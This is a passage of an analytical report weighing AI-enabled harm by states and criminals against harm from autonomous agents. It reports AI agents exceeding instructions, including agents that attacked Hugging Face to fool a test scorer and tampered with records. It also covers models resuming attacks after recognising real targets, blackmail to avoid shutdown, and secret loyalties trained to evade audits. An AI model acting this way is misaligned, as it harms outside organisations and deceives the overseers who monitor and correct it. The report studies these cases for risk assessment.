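| Enough for all the work | 30 | 4 | 0 |

AI's share of the harm could be anywhere from zero to 90%, depending on a staffing decision that outsiders can't see. A small team would have started with the most valuable targets, so AI's share of the stolen secrets is probably lower than its share of the intrusions. In the bottom row, though, AI frees a whole team to attack somebody else, and that harm would show up in a different campaign. The human share may also have been smaller than 10%. In one example from Anthropic, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness while the operator spent two to ten minutes, or 3–4% of the combined time. At that rate, the original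 staff could have handled about one target without AI.

A later Russian campaign took far more data. Anthropic's findings match public reporting that ties the attackers to Midnight Blizzard, a known espionage group. The attackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. They also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. AI agents checked whether security products had detected the attackers' malicious software and, if so, rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. Spies have always replaced tools that defenders discovered, but AI removed much of the time this used to take.

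States may not be the ones who gain most from using AI in cyberattacks. Anthropic found that a lone political activist, a criminal crew and the Russian group all ran campaigns that would previously have required teams of skilled people. A state that already employs hackers gains proportionally less from AI than someone who has none. Impressive state campaigns are therefore weaker evidence that powerful actors account for most of the cyber harm AI adds.

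### The water utility in Monterrey

Between December 2025 and February 2026 an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations with the help of Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. The industrial security firm Dragos analysed one of these intrusions, in early 2026, at the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the attacker was already inside the utility's office network and told Claude to gather information about it. Claude found a server linking the office network to the industrial systems and, without being prompted, identified it as a valuable target. It studied the manufacturer's documentation, compiled lists of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos saw no further evidence that the attacker had got into the industrial systems.

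The data theft is plain misuse, since a well-meaning user would not have broken in. The attempt on the industrial systems is harder to classify, because the idea came from the AI. Anthropic did not want Claude to attack a water utility. The attacker had not asked for it either, but had asked for useful discoveries and was probably pleased with this one. Claude did what an AI serving its user's broader purpose would have done, whereas one strictly following instructions would have reported the server and stopped.

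According to WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), a notice from the water sector's security body, Claude recommended the password attempts and then carried them out. If the attacker approved them in between, the attacker intended them, and Claude was assisting with a step it had proposed itself. If not, the attempts were much closer to an AI system acting on its own, within a crime that a person had started.

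It is also unclear whether the attacker was a powerful actor. It could have been a foreign intelligence service or a lone criminal with two AI subscriptions, and Dragos found no overlap with any group it tracks. The machine-written summary in OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026) describes hackers using AI to plan and execute an attack, but omits that the AI had singled out the industrial systems.

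Dragos found no new techniques in the attack. AI had cut the time needed to develop tools from days or weeks to hours. It also supplied knowledge of industrial systems that the attacker did not seem to have, and without it the attacker might well have ignored the server. The attempt on the server therefore probably happened because of AI, but it failed, and all the actual damage came from the part of the operation that a person had ordered. The case is best counted as a joint one in which misuse accounts for the harm so far.

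### Influence campaigns

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes nine covert campaigns to influence public opinion. It rates the reach of eight of them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one, for content that stays within one community on one platform, to six. One campaign was in category four, three were in category three, three in category two and one in category one.

The campaign in category four spread Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic. A Russian-speaking operator supplied the talking points, and Claude turned them into radio scripts, posts and employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. Anthropic links the operator to the influence branch of Wagner, the Russian mercenary group. Wagner had founded and funded the campaign's radio station in 2017, so the station did not depend on AI to build its audience.

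LKM Company, a French advertising agency, used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and had more than 250 fake accounts comment on them. Hardly any real readers responded, and the campaign stayed in category two. AI multiplied the output of both operations, but only the other one, which had a radio station, reached many people.

These campaigns reached few people partly because Anthropic often detects them while their operators are still building them and bans the accounts before they gain an audience. Campaigns that it missed may have reached more people. Reach also doesn't measure harm. Russian state media used Claude to help spread invented claims about Moldova's president before the parliamentary election of September 2025. One post that Anthropic matched to Claude's output had about 2,000 views, and no one has shown that it changed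 a vote.

An operator whom Anthropic links with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) used AI to write testimony about Sudan for two people to deliver to the UN Human Rights Council as if it were their own. Such testimony can do more damage than a thousand unread posts if even a few diplomats believe it. But human ghostwriters could have written the same speeches, so AI probably added little beyond convenience.

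The companies in these cases were mainly contractors. An Istanbul technology firm sold a platform for manipulating Malaysian politics through about a thousand fake accounts and invented allegations against an opposition politician. The surveillance vendor S2T and the agency LKM also worked for paying clients. AI companies were rarely the perpetrators. In one accusation, reported by The Next Web, Anthropic says its Chinese competitor Moonshot secretly passed customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as its own model's. Some requests across the Chinese labs' campaigns contained sensitive data, in one instance working login details tied to a Russian defence agency. None of these cases resembles a company leader using AI to seize power.

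### Anthropic's dispute with the US defence department

Autonomous weapons and mass surveillance were also the main issues in a legal dispute over who decides how an army may use AI. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the defence department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, which barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote existing surveillance law.

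On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company.

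The courts have disagreed about what followed:

- In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the department's label while it reviewed the case, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported.
- On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and had denied it a fair process. The department remained free to choose another supplier.
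- On 25 September the Washington court upheld a separate designation under a 2018 law by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority saw a dispute over an essential contract term, not a punishment for the company's views.
- On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought in late November that the full court would probably grant one.

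One serious argument for the department, made by Thayer (2026) in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, is that an army cannot plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of technology its missions depend on. The department's demand for all lawful uses also doesn't prove that it intended either of the two uses Anthropic refused. The harm the California court found was the punishment of a critic, which did not require AI, so the dispute does not count as harm done with AI.

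The dispute is better evidence about how much a supplier can restrain a state. The California court found that the limits on military use existed only in the contract, and that Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the department used its model. The Washington majority thought the company had more control, noting that restrictions built into Claude had more than once blocked tasks that government users wanted. Even so, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. If he was right, one company's refusal makes an army use a different model, and perhaps delays it, but does not change what the army does.

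### Old practices and hidden outcomes

A sceptic can accept all these cases and still doubt that AI has made powerful actors much more dangerous, on the grounds that they would have done much the same without it. States spied, bombed the wrong buildings, watched dissidents and ran propaganda stations long before they had language models. The Decoder notes that in the mid-2010s some US target data for Syria was already 10 or 20 years old. Anthropic says that none of the hacking operations in its September report depended on an entirely new technique.

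The sceptic is right about the kinds of harm, but less clearly right about the amount. A shortage of analysts used to protect people whom no one had time to investigate, and AI weakens that protection. There is still no evidence of a large increase in harm, because the record mostly covers what states, armies and companies built and attempted. It rarely includes arrests, deaths or changed votes that would not have happened without AI.

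Secrecy is one reason for the gap. In July 2026 US lawmakers were still demanding the findings of the Pentagon's investigation into the school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the military had also delayed a related intelligence review. But secrecy hides failures as well as harms. The Yemeni cell's failed rocket test is publicly known only because its members asked Claude about it. A secret surveillance system may be sending innocent people to prison or producing files that nobody reads.

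The known cases are also a skewed sample. The law firm Mishcon de Reya warns in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that more skilled attackers may choose open models or other providers. Anthropic's reports describe many Chinese, Russian and Iranian operations, which it could detect because the operators used its ordinary services. It has no comparable view of the US defence department, one of its largest known government customers until 2026. The prominence of America's adversaries in these cases is therefore weak evidence of which governments do the most harm with AI.

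## Harm from AI agents acting outside their instructions so far

When armies and spy agencies do harm with AI, it is often unclear how much of the harm AI added. AI's contribution is clearer when an agent does damage that nobody wanted. When an agent deleted PocketOS's live database and backups in April 2026, nobody was trying to delete them, so the loss would almost certainly not have happened that day without the agent. Finding such cases is harder, as is telling whether an agent went against its instructions or misunderstood them.

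### Everyday failures

Most known failures are small and affect one user or one firm. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, describes a 2026 case in which a man asked his agent to book him into a gym class. The agent hacked the gym's administrative system and interfered with the waiting list. The man meant no harm, and a more obedient agent would have left him on the waiting list, so this was a minor case of harm from autonomous AI.

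Tommy Shaffer Shane, Simon Mylius and Hamish Hobbs searched more widely, collecting posts on X from October 2025 to March 2026 that showed or linked to conversations with AI systems. They looked for signs that a system had lied to its user, ignored instructions, got round safeguards or pursued a goal its operator had not set. According to Intelligibberish's *698 Times AI Lied, Cheated, and Schemed* (2026), they started with 3.39 million posts, and a first screening by a language model left 183,420. Closer scoring and the removal of duplicates left 698 incidents. The monthly number of incidents was 4.9 times as high at the end of the period as at the start.

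The study relies on users' posts on X, as Common Dreams notes. A screenshot can leave out the instruction that led to the behaviour. Few people post about an agent that did its job, so neither the study nor the incident databases give a failure rate. Many of the incidents in the study, like those in the Loss of Control Observatory, may have done no damage.

A critical video summarised by Summify instead attributes most of the rise to the launch of OpenClaw, an easily accessible framework for AI agents, on 25 January 2026. The number of incidents did climb noticeably from late January, so people may simply have been running more agents. For a forecast of total harm, however, it makes little difference whether agents behave worse or people use more of them. The rise would mislead a forecaster only if it came from people posting about failures more often.

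METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has examined a smaller set of cases more closely. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR collected them for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which it published in May 2026 after studying AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

METR picked 18 of the 44 cases from its own tests, where it had found more than 100 cases of cheating and kept the most interesting. Another 24 came from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. The four companies shared only two, anonymously. The list is therefore not a tally of what went wrong at those companies, and a developer that writes openly about its models' misbehaviour looks worse on it than one that doesn't.

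A language model scored each incident on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how much it deceived, but not on how much damage it did. In 25 cases the agent both knowingly exceeded its task and deceived, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. The agent never disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

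METR also asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It judged that the companies' agents could plausibly have started a small one in February or March 2026 but could not have made it hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months. The companies could redact their own non-public information and could leave the exercise without a public announcement. METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. Outsiders therefore cannot check some of the evidence behind its conclusion.

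### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. To measure their full ability, it left out some of the safeguards it applies to its public models.

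The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, two of whom work for METR and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files without permission between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

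The agents appear to have been trying to pass the test. OpenAI (2026) said in its first disclosure that they had gone to Hugging Face for the solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of making contact, the agents had already worked out how to produce the right answer to any task by cheating. The agents expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained that way, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

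Some of the test's tasks had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed as any other. OpenAI concluded that its agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible, and that some took greater risks the longer they worked on it.

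This broke the instructions, which told each agent to use only the specified weakness and warned that other approaches would fail. Some agents noted in their reasoning that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised, but carried on. One stopped for this reason, then resumed when another agent told it to go ahead. Others refused to take part, and at least one called the attack "clearly unethical".

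If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, then no more than 3.5% of the agents launched joined the attack. But joining was normal for agents already in the group. Of the 533 that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined. These agents were not typical, because many had made contact while looking for a way to cheat.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several login credentials for its services. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents reached five customer datasets that seemed connected to test problems, an internal database and a few source-code repositories. They ran code on dozens of the company's servers and took full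 control of one. They also used four accounts on other online services, as OpenAI disclosed in late July.

Hugging Face could repair much of the damage by rebuilding the affected servers and replacing the credentials, but it could not undo the copying of private data. Some agents had put private test data into a public dataset. The company hired forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement.

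OpenAI took about a week to notice that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). On 19 July, an alert about OpenAI's own systems led staff to discover that its agents were responsible, and the company announced this on 21 July.

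OpenAI had missed earlier signs. An internal team saw agents passing messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the managers who handled a related outage in early July did not grasp what this meant, and testing resumed. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

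OpenAI has since locked away the research model and paused some training, and its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. It now requires monitoring for tests of its more capable models. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in September and called the decision to continue testing "reckless". Negligence made the attack possible, but it was still autonomous AI harm because no one at OpenAI wanted the agents to attack another company and their instructions ruled it out.

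For several days the attack looked like misuse. In its statement of 16 July, Hugging Face referred to an "attacker" and wondered whether this person had used a commercial model with its safeguards disabled or a freely downloadable one. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an entry from 20 July, lists the cause as the AI system's "malfunction or misuse". If OpenAI had never traced the attack to its own test, the databases might have attributed it to an unknown criminal. Autonomous AI may therefore have caused some unsolved cyberattacks.

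### The limits of the outside investigation

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI restricted them to examining the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the earlier incidents in training and a later one in which agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems. Their agreement with OpenAI limited them to seven questions about the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and the extent of the security damage.

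The investigators also could not study how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Those two omissions matter most for a forecast, because a detailed account of one week is little help in estimating how often such a week might recur or how bad the next one could be.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. It cut some context about how it had trained and used the main model, and limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They write that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their editing decisions.

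The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' work, many millions of words long or close to it, and had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol made errors that they did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it misled them. They also had no access to the main research model. Their account of the agents' motives is therefore less certain than their estimate of the attack's rough scale, which is well supported because they traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them and found that the 1,300 records covered well over 95% of the message activity.

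### Other tests that reached real systems

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest case was in April. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the end of July, and neither had noticed the access.

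In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 took login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 put software online that ran on 15 outside systems in about an hour. The model used credentials it collected there to get further into a security company's systems. In the third, an unreleased model broke into one company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

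Anthropic considers these failures of test set-up more than failures of alignment. Its prompt told Claude that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm had left the connection open. Claude was asked to carry out a break-in and mistook real companies for part of the exercise. Under Shah and colleagues' distinction, this was a mistake, because Claude did not know that it had real internet access.

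That explanation fits Opus 4.7 less well. In all four of its runs, the model eventually recognised that the company's systems were real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Misalignment better describes what the model did after it recognised that the systems were real. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the milder explanation, although it published the details that count against it.

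Unlike the incident databases, these reviews include the number of runs in which nothing happened. Anthropic's six runs amount to about one in 23,500. According to 80,000 Hours, the UK government's AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions against real targets in 10 of 122 runs of its own test, or about one in 12. The roughly 2,000-fold difference does not show how much more dangerous one organisation's agents are, because Anthropic counted successful access, the institute also counted attempts, and the tests asked agents to do different things. A rate from one test is therefore a poor basis for predicting how agents will behave in an office or a hospital.

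People found more cases once they looked for them. Meta found that its models had also left test environments and hacked companies, according to the Center for AI Safety. In September, independent researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had made roughly 17,000 edits to a German programming wiki in May and June. OpenAI then confirmed an earlier attack on RubyGems, a software service, though it said the agents had done only "benign tasks" there. 80,000 Hours, which regards loss of control over AI as the world's most pressing problem, says that neither the Hugging Face attack nor the incidents discovered after it caused major damage.

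### How the harm compares with that of powerful actors

The harms differ in size and in who suffers them. Companies bore most of the known damage from AI agents, while the victims of states and armies using AI include schoolchildren, dissidents and whole populations under surveillance.

| Case | Who was hurt | Known damage | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US strike on the school in Minab | Pupils and others at the school | At least 157 deaths | No |
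| Surveillance platform in Mali | Users of about 25 million SIM cards | Loss of privacy; any arrests unknown | Only in part |
| Russian espionage campaign | Organisations in Europe and people in a North African state register | Copied mailboxes and over 300,000 identity records | No |
| OpenAI agents' attack | Hugging Face and some customers | Copied data, stolen credentials, compromised servers | Mostly, except for the copied data |
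| Claude's test runs | Three organisations | Stolen credentials and access to company data | Only in part |
| Agents' database deletions | Software firms and their customers | Lost data and interrupted service | Only if another copy survives |

The table shows the total harm in each case. AI added nearly all of it in the agents' cases, but its share in the states' cases is uncertain. Even if AI was responsible for only one in a hundred of the deaths at Minab, that would be one or two people, and none of the agent cases described here killed anyone. Agents have done more harm so far only if AI added almost nothing to the strikes, the surveillance and the espionage. That is possible for any one case but unlikely for all of them.

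Similar thefts can also do very different amounts of harm. A Russian spy agency can use emails stolen from drone makers against Ukraine, and it will probably steal more. The AI agents at Hugging Face were looking for information about a test. After the test ended, no one planned to use the customers' data against them, although anyone who found the copies could have.

Powerful actors often fail. OpenAI uncovered an influence campaign, apparently linked to China's public security system, that used ChatGPT to stir up hostility to data centres. PC Gamer said it achieved "basically nothing". Counting attempts would exaggerate the harm such actors do, just as counting METR's 44 cases would exaggerate the harm done by agents. Powerful actors have still caused much more known damage than agents, because a few of their operations were very large.

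Agents had little authority during the period this comparison covers. OpenAI's agents were taking a test, and the agent at the gym controlled one man's bookings, while armies and ministries already had missiles, telephone networks and police. The record shows what each did with the power it had, and agents may have far more by 2036.

### The dispute over the July attack

Two days after the report, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote in a personal essay that the attack felt more than halfway from the cheating publicly known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. In the earlier cases, single agents altered a test or looked up its answers, whereas in July hundreds of agents divided up the work over several days. Some risked failing their own tasks to help the others, and some tampered with the records of what they had done.

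Cotra argued that another jump of this size could lead agents to try to keep a hidden group of agents running inside an AI company, and that they might then gain control of the company. She expects the most capable agents to be able to set up such a group within six months, or by about the end of February 2027, but she did not predict a takeover by that date.

"Halfway" is hard to assess because nobody has a way to measure the distance. The agents had advanced a long way in coordination, but much less in their aims. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' reasoning about tampering with records always concerned the automatic scorer, never people. The agents ran on computers that OpenAI had assigned to the test, and the attack faded on 12 July when many of their runs ended, for reasons the investigators do not know. On Stix and colleagues' scale, this was at most a bounded loss of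 control, which is damaging but containable.

Others see the attack mainly as a badly contained test that did limited damage. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* compares the attacker to a bear that tries every cooler on a campsite until one opens. Most of the attacker's roughly 17,600 actions failed, and it issued destructive commands only in a trial mode that changes nothing. Casper, an expert interviewed by Scientific American, thought OpenAI had not isolated the test particularly well. Saxe, another expert interviewed, said OpenAI should probably have cut the test off from the outside world altogether, but he also expects people to look back on the attack as an inflection point in AI safety.

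Poor containment let the agents reach Hugging Face, but it doesn't explain why so many of them joined the attack. OpenAI concluded that the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. However, OpenAI also found that the model's tendency to compromise computer systems in this test can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. If that result holds elsewhere, agents that companies sell are less dangerous than the attack suggests, but the attack would still be a fair guide to the danger from models they test internally without those protections.

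Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* criticises the economist Tyler Cowen for taking comfort in the small amount of damage, arguing that a patient with early cancer should not relax because the first symptom is a mild cough. The comparison assumes that the danger will grow, which is part of what the two sides disagree about. But the blog is right that a mild first case tells us little about later ones. We would expect the first incidents to be small whether or not agents are becoming dangerous, so both views predicted roughly what happened in July.

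People also disagree about whether the agents were doing as they were told. Astral Codex Ten points out that they broke an explicit rule of the test, but may have been doing what their training had rewarded. If developers' training tasks are also impossible to solve honestly, models will learn to cheat. OpenAI found some support for this in its own records, which showed that complex forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training reinforced them. This diagnosis is more hopeful than an unexplained urge to attack, because developers can repair faulty tasks if they find the faults before models exploit them.

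In July, Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who takes the danger of misalignment seriously, warned against claiming too much about the attack. He suspected that OpenAI had given some of the models no alignment training, in which case the attack would not show that such training fails. Only about 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. The rest ran on a research model, and the published investigation does not establish whether that model had alignment training, because OpenAI removed some details of how it was trained.

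## What controlled experiments show about each danger

In an experiment, researchers can change one condition, keep the rest the same and count the failures as well as the successes. Nobody can rerun the July attack on Hugging Face with a differently trained model to see whether the agents would behave better. In an uplift trial, researchers give some people AI and others only ordinary tools, then compare how well they do the same task. In a behaviour test, they put a model in a constructed situation, such as a job at a fictional company, and record what it does. Uplift trials concern only misuse, but behaviour tests can examine either danger, because the model may obey a harmful order or do harm that nobody ordered.

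### People with and without AI

The largest laboratory trial of AI assistance in biology found no clear benefit. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. All had internet access, and a randomly assigned half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model the production of a virus.

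Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So few people finished that the data are consistent with AI greatly reducing success or more than doubling it. When the researchers later pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, but the interval for this estimate (0.74 to 2.62) also includes no effect. People with AI tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful source.

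AI helped much more when the work was on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave 57 novices biology questions and programming tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, according to a comparison of such studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). The gap between the two trials suggests that the need for manual skill was still a barrier to novices in 2025. Both trials used models that are now well behind the best, so neither result is a reliable estimate for 2026, let alone 2036.

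In cyber security, *Beyond Automation* (2026) paired 40 people by their experience of penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. One person in each pair could use a coding agent running on a DeepSeek model, and the other could not use any language model. The agent also attacked the same systems alone and did not get into any internal machine. That failure may reflect the limits of this agent more than those of AI in general, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July without a person guiding them.

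These trials are only weak evidence about powerful actors. An army or a spy agency already employs virologists and hackers, so whether a student can learn to grow cells matters little to them. Experts have less to learn from AI, but they are also better at noticing its mistakes. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices gained so little partly because they missed those mistakes. The comparison in the *Threshold Exceedance Framework* includes one trial with 30 experts, which Anthropic ran in 2024. It found no significant uplift, but it tested Claude 3, a model several generations old.

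So far, states have mostly gained labour from AI, as with the surveillance platform in Mali. To measure that gain, researchers would have to compare security services with and without AI, and no government is likely to volunteer.

### Orders to seize or abuse power

A person seizing power needs helpers, and human helpers sometimes refuse. Several research groups have tested whether AI models would refuse too. In *The Dictatorship Eval*, Hall gave five models 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarian governments. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every direct request, such as one to build a system that identifies protest organisers by their faces. Grok 4 complied with half of these requests and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%.

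The differences almost disappeared when Hall asked for a routine change to existing software, such as fixing a bug in a social credit database. All five models complied almost every time, even though the code's purpose was obvious. This is the more realistic test, because a security service building a surveillance system mostly needs ordinary engineering.

Later scores are higher for some models. *The Alignment Tax*, from Live in the Future, reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 91% of requests and Llama 4 Maverick refused none. But according to Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, Anthropic now uses his scenarios to train its models as well as to test them. A high score may therefore partly reflect training on the test scenarios, and Hall wants new ones that developers cannot see in advance.

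*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on requests for help gaining power or reducing someone else's. The requests named a goal but no method, so a model could not refuse because of the method.

| Request | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Gain power without taking it from anyone | 3.1% |
| Reduce another party's power | 14.5% |
| Take power from another party (all cases) | 23.6% |
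| Take power from an individual | 13.8% |
| Take power from a society | 41.3% |

The models were more cautious when more people stood to lose, but they still helped with most attempts to take power from a society. Some of that help was harmless, since the requests included office politics and fiction. The user's existing position made little difference. Martorell and colleagues found that, across all the requests that shift power, the odds of refusal rose by about a third with each step from newcomer to established to dominant. They could not detect the effect within any single type of request.

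Refusals can also work in a ruler's favour, as when a model fixes the ruler's database but won't help a citizen evade an illegitimate decree. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison and Manuali (2026) asked models to help people get round rules that were absurd, deeply unjust, imposed by an illegitimate authority or open to a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of 14,650 such requests.

Most models also help with state propaganda at least some of the time, according to *InfoOps Bench* (Neudert and Gallacher, 2026), which tested 17 models on tasks based on real influence operations by authoritarian states. All but one of the Chinese models complied far less often when a claim was factual but critical of China, with rates 55 to 78 percentage points lower than for similar harmless claims.

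Some models also help company leaders break the law. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) had agents work for a fictional founder who was closing his start-up and wanted to hide a $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 falsified company records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

A powerful actor can choose which model to use, so the spread in refusal rates between models matters more than the average. The most compliant model in PowerBench refused only 1% of the requests that shift power. Hall also points out that these tests examine public versions, whereas the head of an AI company can change the model itself. Refusal therefore mainly hinders officials who must use a particular commercial product.

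### Loyalties hidden in a model

A more ambitious plotter could give everyone a model that secretly serves one person. Lamerton and Roger (2026) built such models for *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* to test whether auditors could find the loyalty. They trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5, a freely available model, to encourage political violence or sabotage that would benefit one politician, but only if the user already held extreme views. The models did this in about 70% of conversations that fit these conditions, and in at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

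Auditors who could only prompt the models and read their output found nothing, even when they knew which situations would trigger the loyalty. When they knew the politician's name but not the trigger, the best result for any technique on the three models was 17%. Checking the training data worked better. When 12.5% of the data came from the attack, an AI monitor gave seven of 100 sampled conversations its highest suspicion rating, and five of them were part of the attack. At 3.125%, it gave three conversations that rating, and one was part of the attack.

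The planted loyalty was so narrow that it often failed to appear in conversations unlike those the model was trained on. This made it hard to find but would limit its use in a coup. A loyalty that worked across many situations would probably give auditors more chances to see it, although a well-funded attacker could hide it better.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of secrets. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including loyalty to a country. An AI investigator then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the investigator could only chat, and in 58% when it also had the best extra tool. The rate for loyalties alone could be quite different, because some of the other behaviours, such as flattery, show up in ordinary conversation. The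 investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might do better.

These experiments assume an honest auditor with access to the model or its data. The results therefore apply less to loyalties planted by a company's leader than to those planted by outside attackers, because the leader may also control the training data and decide who sees it. The Foundation for American Innovation describes a similar problem in the US government, where the only agencies in a position to look for secret loyalties belong to the executive branch.

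### Harm that nobody ordered

In 2025 Anthropic tested models from several companies in fictional offices and gave them a reason to misbehave. Some models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. In other scenarios, models engaged in corporate espionage or took actions that would have led to a death. Lynch and colleagues note that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests.

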